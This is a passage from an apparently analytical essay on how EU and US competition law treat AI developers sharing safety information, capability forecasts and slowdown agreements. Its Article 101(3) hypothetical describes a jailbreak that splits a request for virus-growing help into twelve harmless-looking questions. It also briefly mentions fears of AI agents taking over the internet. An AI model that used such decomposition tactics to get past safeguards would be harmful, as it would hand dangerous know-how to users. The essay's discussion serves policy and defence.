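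Developers can discuss an outside group's published forecast, such as the 2026 International AI Safety Report, with much less risk. Independent experts who don't sell AI models wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and customers and competitors can all read it. Its scenarios and forecasts draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

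The risk comes from what developers add to published forecasts. If A's head of safety tells a counterpart at B that a published date is "about two years too late", B learns A's own forecast for the field and can compare it with the public evidence, as before. An outside group could also become a hub if it collected developers' unpublished estimates and discussed them with other developers before publication.

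### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

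That chapter requires each signatory to have a safety framework with "systemic risk tiers", which are much like capability thresholds. A signatory must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not reached.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the framework to contain, for each risk with systemic risk tiers, "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models" (Measure 1.1, point (2)(c)). Signatories may give time ranges or probability distributions, and must justify their estimates, including the assumptions and uncertainties. The estimates "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

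A signatory must therefore forecast its own models' capabilities, the most sensitive kind of forecast. If its best model has reached tier 2 for cyberattacks, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model above that tier. That date may come well before the launch, because the wording refers to having a model, not selling it.

The chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must consider:

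- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Several estimates together can reveal more than any one of them. If a company expects to pass its next tier for three of these risks in the same month, a competitor who saw these estimates would suspect that a single new model is due then.

The words about other providers only give permission, so a signatory can comply by using its own data and published forecasts, without speaking to a competitor. Each signatory also defines its own tiers, so they differ between companies. Two developers that wanted to combine their estimates would first have to agree on a common milestone. This would make each company's figure more useful to safety researchers and also easier for a rival to interpret.

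### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. By the time they release a model, they must also give it a report on that model's risks. The report includes a high-level description of how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ in ability, and what new safeguards they plan. A provider that sent the same description privately to a rival would disclose several future product characteristics.

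The AI Office is not a competitor, however, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires it to treat the information it obtains, including trade secrets, as confidential under Article 78. Signatories publish only summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. METR (2025) offers a template framework, based mainly on the chapter, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A company that uses the template can give the AI Office that section in full and cut the dates from its public summary.

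The chapter's recitals note that what signatories report about "future developments and future business activities" may change. This protects a company whose forecast proves wrong, but it would not help the company argue that the forecast was too uncertain to matter to a rival. That is because even a tentative plan can be sensitive under EU competition law.

### Exchanges that the law requires or encourages

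According to the European Union, information exchanges that the law requires fall outside Article 101(1). A firm that has no choice about what it discloses is not voluntarily coordinating with its rivals. Article 101 still applies if a law or public authority only encourages firms to share information, or lets them decide what to share.

The European Commission illustrates this with an EU regulation that allows companies to share information to reduce animal testing. The purpose is good and the legislator supports it, but the companies must not reveal their market strategies or share technical information beyond what the regulation requires. Where possible, they should use ranges or aggregated figures. Exchanging the information less often may also make it less sensitive.

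Measure 1.1 gives developers even less protection than a legal duty to share would. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, joining the Code is voluntary and a company can opt out of individual chapters, although it can then no longer rely on the Code to show compliance with the duties those chapters cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises Article 55 as four duties: to evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep models secure. None of them requires developers to exchange forecasts with competitors.

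The Code obliges a signatory only to produce an estimate. The signatory decides whether to consult other providers, which ones to consult and how much to tell them. Article 101 applies to those decisions, even if the signatory had to follow the Code once it had signed.

The chapter's recitals encourage cooperation more generally. They mention the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and the possibility that companies will agree to share information relevant to systemic risks. They also require "proportionate protection of sensitive information and compliance with applicable Union law", which includes Article 101, so the drafters evidently did not mean to create an exemption from it.

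The EU could protect exchanges of forecasts from Article 101 by obliging developers to make them and specifying the contents. The protection would cover only what the duty required. For example, if developers had to tell each other whether they expected to pass a capability tier within a year, and developer A told developer B that it expected to do so on 10 June, Article 101 would still apply to the disclosure of the date.

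### The signatories' taskforce

The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, they discussed how to estimate when AI systems might reach capability levels that could pose systemic risks, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. One method discussed was to combine different companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry.

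Talking about such a method is fairly safe. Participants could discuss whether to ask for dates or probabilities, how to phrase a common milestone, and how to score old forecasts against what happened, all without disclosing an estimate. It would be riskier for the chair to ask each company when it expected to pass its next tier for cyberattacks. Competitors in the room would hear every answer, even though each company may give the same answer to the AI Office in its confidential framework.

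The AI Office's presence doesn't change this. An invitation from the chair to share figures is encouragement by a public authority, so Article 101 still applies. At most, the invitation might lower the fine, since the Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines list encouragement by public authorities as a mitigating circumstance. The AI Office also can't bind the courts, which would decide any claim for damages.

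The fourth meeting, on 17 July, came closer to the participants' commercial conduct. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which, like the one in OpenAI's framework, take into account a competitor's release of a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. General criteria for such clauses are a regulatory matter, but a company that explained when it would invoke its own clause would tell rivals how it would react to their conduct. If rivals also had its capability forecast, they could estimate when it would have a model ready for that reaction.

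### An invented pool of forecasts

The companies and numbers in this example are invented. Developers A, B and C each estimate how many months away they are from having a model that can complete a network intrusion unaided. A's estimate is 4 months, B's is 9 and C's is 14. They send these figures to a trustee, an independent service provider that collects them under confidentiality agreements and publishes only the average, which is 9 months.

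If A and B share their estimates with each other, they can calculate C's, because the three add up to 27. If only A and B had taken part, the average would have been 6.5 and the total 13, and each could have calculated the other's estimate without being told it, by subtracting its own from the total.

This pool would fail the usual standard. Participants in a data pool should in principle see only their own information and the final aggregate, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, and Steptoe advises compiling the data so that members cannot disaggregate it. The trustee could publish a less precise figure or recruit more contributors:

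| Contributors | What the trustee publishes | What A and B can work out together |
|---|---|---|
| Three | An average of exactly 9 months | C's estimate is 14 months. |
| Three | An average of 9, rounded to the nearest month | C's estimate is between 12.5 and 15.5 months. |
| Three | "The average is between 6 and 12 months" | C's estimate is between 5 and 23 months. |
| Ten | An average of exactly 9 months | The other eight estimates average about 9.6 months. |

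With three contributors, the uncertainty about C's estimate is three times as wide as the published range. Rounding to the nearest month therefore hides very little, while a six-month range leaves A and B with an 18-month window for C's estimate. The trustee should choose its ranges before it sees the data. If it published the lowest and highest estimates, 4 and 14, B would know both its rivals' figures, though not which belonged to whom. A median would be no better, because the median of three estimates is one company's figure.

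A larger pool protects each company's estimate better, as long as the other estimates are hard to guess. In a pool of ten, nine companies would have to share their estimates with each other to work out the tenth exactly. But if six of the ten are small developers whose progress is easy to follow from outside, their estimates add little uncertainty, and the pool protects the other four about as well as a pool of four would. A large pool may also be hard to assemble. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties for systemic risk.

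Changes in membership can reveal a developer's estimate even if members don't share their estimates with each other. Suppose developer D joins the original pool of three a week later, and the average falls from 9 months to 8. The total has risen from 27 (3 × 9) to 32 (4 × 8), so if the others haven't changed their estimates, D's must be 5 months. Anybody who saw both averages can calculate this. The trustee could reduce the risk by admitting members only on fixed dates, when everybody submits a new estimate.

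All these precautions make the pool less useful for safety. An average of 9 months conceals that A may be only 4 months from a dangerous ability, and a wide range conceals even more. The trustee could instead announce that at least one contributor expects to reach such an ability within 6 months. As with pooled test results, this would be a useful warning, but it would conceal the contributor's identity only if the group were large.

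Signatories also probably do not need such a pool to comply with Measure 1.1. To forecast its own models' capabilities, a developer mainly needs its own test results and compute plans, which it already has. Other companies' estimates may help it find mistakes. For example, if it expects a capability to take twice as long to arrive as everyone else does, it may have underestimated how quickly models improve after training. But published forecasts serve this purpose too, and developers can compare their methods without exchanging the dates they forecast.

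The AI Office could also produce the industry view itself, since it receives each signatory's estimates in full. Developers would not have to send their figures to competitors or to a trustee the competitors had hired. The AI Office would still have to protect confidential information, so it would need the same precautions before publishing an average. Its data would also be incomplete, because Meta, for example, is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Even so, this alternative would make it harder for developers to show that pooling their forecasts privately was indispensable, as Article 101(3) requires.

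## How harmful such exchanges are and whether a safety purpose matters

Developers need the defence in Article 101(3) only if their exchange restricts competition. To establish a restriction by object, an authority must be able to predict the harm without measuring it. In *Budapest Bank* (2020), a case about fees for card payments, the Court of Justice looked for reliable and robust experience that such an agreement is harmful by nature. Without such experience of AI evaluation results, an authority would have to explain the harm through economic reasoning, and economic models make conflicting predictions. Well-informed rivals compete less in models of collusion, but in the best-known model of a race to build AI, they may compete so hard that they neglect safety.

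### How shared information helps firms to collude

Firms that want to collude have to settle on common terms, notice when one of them cheats, and respond fast enough to make cheating unprofitable. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) explains why cheating is hard to notice. A firm that secretly cuts its price takes a few customers from each rival, and the rivals can't tell whether the loss comes from cheating or is an ordinary drop in sales. Exchanging individual sales figures lets them tell the difference.

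An AI developer can prepare a new model in secret, and although its rivals will see the launch, they need time to respond. In an example with invented figures, developers A and B have tacitly settled on one major model a year, although each could work faster, and each earns €100 million a month. If A launches early, it earns €160 million a month until B responds with a new model eight months later. After that they compete harder and earn €60 million a month each. Over the twelve months after its launch, A therefore gains 8 × €60 million = €480 million and loses 4 × €40 million = €160 million, which leaves it €320 million better off than if it had not launched early.

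Now A and B start exchanging test results for every checkpoint. B sees A's strong new checkpoint four months before the launch and begins its response at once, so A has the market to itself for only four months. By launching early, A would gain 4 × €60 million = €240 million and lose 8 × €40 million = €320 million, a net loss of €80 million. A therefore waits, and customers get the better model later, even though neither company has mentioned a launch date.

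The exchange does this damage because it helps A and B maintain a slow pace they already keep. Without such a pace to maintain, B would respond sooner and customers would benefit. An authority relying on this theory would therefore need some reason to think that developers have a common understanding or could easily reach one. Frequent changes of market leader make such an understanding less likely.

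There is good evidence that transparency can raise prices under some conditions. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual makers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. But concrete is a standard product with a price per cubic metre, so each producer could see exactly who was undercutting whom. An AI model's score on a virology evaluation is a much less precise guide to what a rival is doing.

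Information can also weaken competition without collusion. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) models firms racing for a patent. A firm that can see it is slightly behind may give up immediately, because the leader can match any extra effort. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, the one behind has a chance to overtake, so both keep working. This theory fits AI development better than Stigler's because it concerns firms that compete to finish first.

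### The race to the precipice

Safety researchers worry about the opposite reaction. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Hua and Belfield cite it among the works on the danger of a race. In the model, each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

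A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead, Δ, determines how safe the winner is. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. To win instead, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth. It prefers to win if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), that is, if s is more than Δ/e. The leader therefore can't safely go above:

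s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1)

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The chance rises to 80% if the lead is only 0.2.

The paper concludes that information increases the danger, whether teams learn about their own capability or their rivals'. But its model's results are more mixed for companies deciding whether to talk to each other. The table shows the average chance of disaster with two teams.

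| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

AI developers test their own models, so the first column of percentages, where teams don't know their own strength, never applies to them. Exchanging results moves them from the second column, where each team knows only its own strength, to the third, where teams also know their rivals'. That raises the risk in the first row, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the third. Much of the danger that the paper attributes to information comes from teams knowing their own strength.

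In the earlier model, the team with the higher c − s always wins, however small the difference. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager allowed for less decisive races, in which a team that is slightly ahead is only slightly more likely to win. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that teams compete harder and cut safety when they discover they are evenly matched, but compete less and take more care when they discover that one of them is far ahead.

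In these models, the teams know exactly how much risk they take when they cut precautions, and they can learn only who is ahead. But real safety warnings are often about the danger itself. A developer that hears that AI models like its own can help someone grow a virus may become more careful, even if it also learns that the race is close.

### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

Competition lawyers fear that informed rivals will slow down, while the concern in the race model is that they will speed up. Either reaction is possible, depending on what the rivals learn. The reactions in the table are inferences from the models, except for the last, which the models don't cover.

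| What A and B learn | Likely reaction | For customers | For safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are almost level. | Both hurry. | New models arrive sooner. | Worse, because both test less |
| A is far ahead. | A takes its time, and B may give up. | New models arrive later. | Usually better |
| Both are holding back. | Both continue to wait. | New models arrive later. | Better only if they use the time for safety work |
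| Their models may share a dangerous flaw. | Each tests for it. | There may be a short delay. | Better |

In the middle two rows, the event the authority would object to is also the safety benefit. In the first row, developers would have a decent economic argument against finding a restriction by object. If theory can't predict whether an exchange makes firms compete less or more, an authority should have to study its effects. But developers who claim a safety purpose would be reluctant to argue that the exchange made them race faster. *Banco BPN* also weakens the economic argument, because the Court didn't require proof that an exchange makes firms behave alike.

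Developers should try to keep their exchanges within the last row. A warning about a shared flaw does the least damage to competition, and the race model gives little reason to fear it, provided that the warning doesn't also reveal how far the sender's development has progressed.

### A good purpose and a restriction by object

The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a legitimate aim does not prevent conduct from being a restriction by object. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Ireland's ten main beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, and those that stayed in the market would compensate those that left. The companies argued that they were rescuing an industry with too many slaughterhouses. The Court held that an agreement can have an anticompetitive object even if it also pursues legitimate objectives, and that those objectives should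 be considered under Article 101(3).

Benefits to competition can matter earlier. In *Generics (UK)* (2020), about payments to keep cheaper medicines off the market, the Court accepted that an authority must take such benefits into account as part of the context. They must be proven, relevant and specific to the agreement, and significant enough to cast reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful in itself. A developer that passed on a method of bypassing safeguards could argue that both companies' products became safer, and therefore better. Hua and Belfield support this argument by calling responsible development an essential parameter of competition between AI companies. But if it is, information about a rival's safety work is also more likely to be strategic.

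Another exception, from *Wouters* (2002), used to look more promising. The Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court found that the ban restricted competition but did not infringe the treaty, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. *Meca-Medina* (2006) applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules. To qualify, a rule must pursue a legitimate aim in the public interest, be genuinely necessary for that aim, and restrict competition no more than necessary.

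On 21 December 2023, the Court held in *European Superleague Company* and *International Skating Union* that the *Wouters* exception covers only conduct that restricts competition by effect. The first case concerned rules that let football's governing bodies block new competitions, and the second concerned similar rules in speed skating. The Court confirmed this outside sport in *Em akaunt BG* (2024), which concerned minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers. If an exchange of launch dates restricts competition by object, its participants therefore can't rely on *Wouters*, however serious the danger they wanted to avoid.

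The exception may still help with rules that restrict competition only by effect, especially if a body with a regulatory role adopts them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body might require members to report serious vulnerabilities to each other within 48 hours. It could defend that rule as necessary for public safety, whereas two companies that telephone each other have no comparable rule to defend. The body's case would be weaker if the rule also required members to report when each affected model would launch.

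### Necessary for a wider project

An exchange may also escape the prohibition if it is an ancillary restriction, meaning one that a lawful project cannot work without. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court held that the restriction must be proportionate to the project, and that the project must be impossible without it, not just more difficult or less profitable.

If two developers build a filter together to recognise requests for help with nerve agents, they need to train it on examples of requests that got past each company's safeguards. They can't do this without sharing some examples, so that part of the exchange probably qualifies. They might find it convenient to know when each company's next model will be ready for the filter, but they don't need to know this if they agree on a technical format and each company installs the filter when it chooses.

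This is a good reason for developers to define a project before they start talking. A court could then check each disclosure against a written description of the filter, its purpose and the data it needs. A general claim to have been cooperating on AI safety is too vague for that test, because almost any information could be useful for AI safety.

### Article 101(3) and one set of test results

If neither argument works, the developers must satisfy all four conditions of Article 101(3). The following hypothetical exchange can be used to test them. In January, developer A finds that its unreleased model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if the user splits the request into twelve harmless-looking questions. A sends developer B the twelve questions, its model's success rate (14 out of 20 attempts), and the date by which it expects to fix the problem. B tries the questions on its own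 unreleased model, gets harmful answers in 9 out of 20 attempts, and postpones its launch by a month to add a filter.

A and B must first prove a real efficiency. A safer product can count, since efficiencies include improvements in quality. B's tests before and after the filter would be good evidence of this. A general claim that cooperation lowers the chance of catastrophe would be much weaker, because an authority could counter it with the race model, in which information about rivals sometimes increases the danger.

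The condition that consumers get a fair share is harder to meet, because an epidemic would harm everybody, whereas B's customers bear the delay. The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines cover a similar problem in their chapter on sustainability agreements, such as agreements to pollute less. Under these guidelines, benefits to society as a whole count if the consumers in the market substantially overlap with the people who benefit, and if those consumers' share of the benefit outweighs the harm they suffer.

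It is unclear whether the Commission would treat AI safety as a sustainability issue, but the same calculation is possible. Suppose the delay costs B's customers €200 million in lost benefits. An epidemic would cause €1 trillion of damage, and the filter lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, an expected benefit of €1 billion. If consumers in this market would suffer 30% of the damage, their share of the benefit is €300 million, and the condition is met. With a reduction of only 0.05 points, their share would be €150 million, which is less than the customers' loss, so the condition would not be met. Nobody can measure such a probability that precisely, and the companies bear the burden of proof.

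A and B are most likely to fail on indispensability. B needed the twelve questions to test its model. The success rate told B how many attempts to make, but A could have written "try each sequence at least 20 times" instead. B didn't need A's repair date at all. They would also have to explain why A could not have sent the questions through an evaluator or a public agency. They might answer that this would have taken weeks and B was about to launch.

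A and B should meet the last condition, because one warning between two developers leaves them free to compete on price, abilities and launch dates. The condition would be harder to meet if every leading developer took part and all delayed their next models by a month.

Article 101(3) thus probably protects sharing the twelve questions but not the date. A bare list of questions is unlikely to be commercially sensitive anyway, though it may suggest that A is testing something new. The defence is therefore most useful for information that is both relevant to safety and commercially sensitive, such as the fact that the flaw appears only in models above a certain level of ability. B may need to know this to judge whether its own model is at risk, but it also reveals something about A's model.

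Hua and Belfield were more optimistic. They examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation under EU law, looking for ways to keep each one outside Article 101(1) or bring it within Article 101(3), and concluded that careful structuring should prevent serious problems. That is still sound advice for sharing methods or general warnings. But their article appeared in spring 2021, a few months before the Commission decided *Car Emissions* and well before the sports rulings and *Banco BPN*. Developers now have less room for error when structuring an exchange, because a safety purpose is harder to plead once the exchange counts as a restriction by object.

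### An agreement to slow down

An agreement to slow down is a much more serious restriction than a warning, and the safety case for it is more ambitious. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. One company can't gain the extra time for everyone by slowing down alone. Felstead recalls that a 2023 open letter asked all laboratories to pause training for six months, and that none did because none could be confident the others would follow.

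Under EU law, the agreement would resemble the Irish beef processors' plan, except that it would restrict training runs rather than slaughterhouse capacity. An authority would probably treat it as a restriction by object, so its legality would depend on whether it qualified for an exemption under Article 101(3).

The nearest helpful precedent is *CECED* (2000), in which the Commission exempted an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object, but estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying the better machines. The manufacturers could also still compete on price, design and other features. AI developers could argue that a pause likewise removes only the most dangerous products. But washing-machine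 buyers recovered the extra cost through lower electricity bills, which the Commission could calculate, while the benefit of a pause depends on disputed estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A pause would also hold back the developers' best products, rather than their worst as in the washing-machine agreement.

Developers could still make a stronger case that an agreed pause is indispensable than they could for most exchanges, because a pause by one company might only let a less careful competitor take the lead. They would have to show that no public authority could impose the pause in time, and that it would end as soon as the safety work allowed. A pause until "the risks are under control" would let the companies decide how long customers wait.

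US law may be stricter than EU law about justifications for a restriction. If a court treats an agreement as illegal per se, it doesn't examine the justification, as Felstead explains. Even under the more flexible "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm, safety may not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Under Article 101(3), developers can at least present evidence of safety benefits for any kind of restriction.

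Felstead also considers a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests their models and, if one fails, tells the other developers to pause. He finds this more defensible under US law than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. In the EU, the auditor would be the hub of an arrangement that every developer understood, so the separate contracts would give little protection.

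A legal duty to slow down would avoid most of these problems, because companies that merely obeyed it would not be colluding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay, of 30 November 2026, proposes principles for AI legislation that include a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

### The argument over a waiver

The companies disagree about what they need until there is such a law. Huamani reported that Amodei, in his September essay, suggested the US government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without having to take part in them. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

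The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because they may concern different kinds of exchange. OpenAI's policy chief cited the precedent of airlines, which already share sensitive safety information under existing law. Yildirim adds that the Obama administration had clarified that companies may share information to defend against cyberattacks. These are good precedents for exchanging information about vulnerabilities, but they would not help much with Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress.

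Critics suspect the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name", through which dominant laboratories would set the rules for everyone else. Yildirim reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, since the regulation could keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones coordinate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in *Washington Monthly*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

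Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest of its own. Its objection is still serious when applied to any scheme in which a few leaders decide how fast the whole industry may go, but much weaker against a rule that lets any developer warn any other about a dangerous flaw. The subscribers who sued the companies in California make a similar distinction. According to Huamani, they object to an agreement among the companies that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to each company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

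In July 2026, US Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Yildirim describes as giving AI laboratories exceptions from antitrust law to make safety coordination easier. At one stage that year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

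Supporters of such measures emphasise security. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that legal uncertainty is why American developers are not working together to stop foreign competitors from copying their models' abilities. Felstead's earlier article for Lawfare suggested that Congress could model an exemption on the existing one for sharing information about cyberattacks, or that antitrust agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A security exemption could be narrow, because companies can describe an attack without disclosing when their next model will launch.

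### What the Commission's leaders have said

The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke about a "democratic, competitive and sustainable future" for AI at Fordham University's annual competition conference in New York on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay. In the extract published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement the first line of defence in keeping markets open, and said a key aim of her term had been stopping large technology companies from using their old dominance to take over AI.

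The EU's antitrust chief also argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Her argument is close to the opposite of the race model. Competition gives developers a reason to be careful if customers care about safety and can easily switch, but much less reason if the danger falls mostly on people who aren't customers. A US official at the same event was more open to collaboration between developers and wanted to hear more before deciding whether it was a problem.

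The day before, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had seemed to take Amodei's side by calling for the pacing of frontier AI models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Her position and Ribera's are compatible, because she may want legislators to set the pace, while Ribera objects to companies setting it together. Neither speech is a legal assurance, so a developer that agreed with its rivals to slow down after hearing von der Leyen would still have to defend the agreement under Article 101.

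### Why an American exemption stops at the border

A US waiver, or an act based on the Banks–Schiff bill, would change only US law. The Court of Justice dealt with almost the same situation in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment. American pulp exporters had coordinated their prices through an association that the US Webb–Pomerene Act exempted from American antitrust law. The exporters argued that the Commission was interfering with US policy. The Court saw no conflict between the two legal systems, because the Act allowed export cartels but didn't require them, so the exporters could obey both sets of rules by not colluding.

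AI developers with a US waiver would be in the same position. US law would permit them to talk but not require it, and if their discussions affected launches in Europe, they would still risk a fine from the Commission and damages claims in national courts. A US law that ordered them to share results or slow down would give them a stronger defence, because they could no longer comply with both US and EU law by staying silent. The Court didn't have to decide how to resolve such a conflict.

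A waiver could still matter in Europe as evidence. If it covered only specified categories of information and required a public official to attend, developers who kept to its terms could show that they had tried to limit the exchange. The waiver might also influence the Commission's priorities. But developers can't rely on a US decision not to prosecute to predict what the Commission will do.

### What the Commission can offer

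Since 2004, companies have had to assess their agreements themselves instead of notifying the Commission and waiting for approval. But under a 2022 notice, the Commission may reduce the uncertainty by issuing an informal guidance letter. Existing law must not already make the answer clear, and a letter must be useful enough to justify the work, for example because the products are economically important or other companies face the same question. Sharing AI evaluation results seems to meet both conditions.

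The developers would have to describe a real plan in detail, since the Commission doesn't answer hypothetical questions. Asking whether they may share safety information would be too general. They could ask about a channel through which five named companies would exchange methods for bypassing safeguards within 48 hours, without scores, model names or dates, and which any other developer could join. The Commission would normally refuse to answer if a similar question were pending before the Court of Justice, or if an authority or national court were already examining the plan, but a lawsuit in California wouldn't prevent it from answering.

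A guidance letter doesn't bind the courts or the national competition authorities. The Commission can also change its mind, but would not normally fine a company that relied on the letter in good faith and described the facts correctly. The Commission publishes its letters without business secrets, so one letter could guide the whole industry. It issued the first two under the 2022 notice in July 2025, one on the joint purchase of electric equipment for ports and the other on joint negotiations over patent licences for cars. Both involved companies acting together as buyers, so the letters are of little help to companies that want to share test results.

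In an emergency, the Commission can act faster. In April 2020, during the Covid pandemic, it sent a "comfort letter" to an association of medicine producers that wanted to coordinate production and stocks to prevent shortages in hospitals. A similar letter could cover exchanges about a dangerous flaw that several AI models share, perhaps on condition that the companies exchange only what they need to fix it and stop once it is fixed.

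Under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can also decide on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, where the public interest requires it. Unlike a letter, this is a formal decision that national authorities and courts may not contradict. The Commission is not known to have adopted one. It is now revising the regulation, partly, it says, to keep up with the digital economy, so developers who want a quicker procedure for safety cooperation can ask for one.
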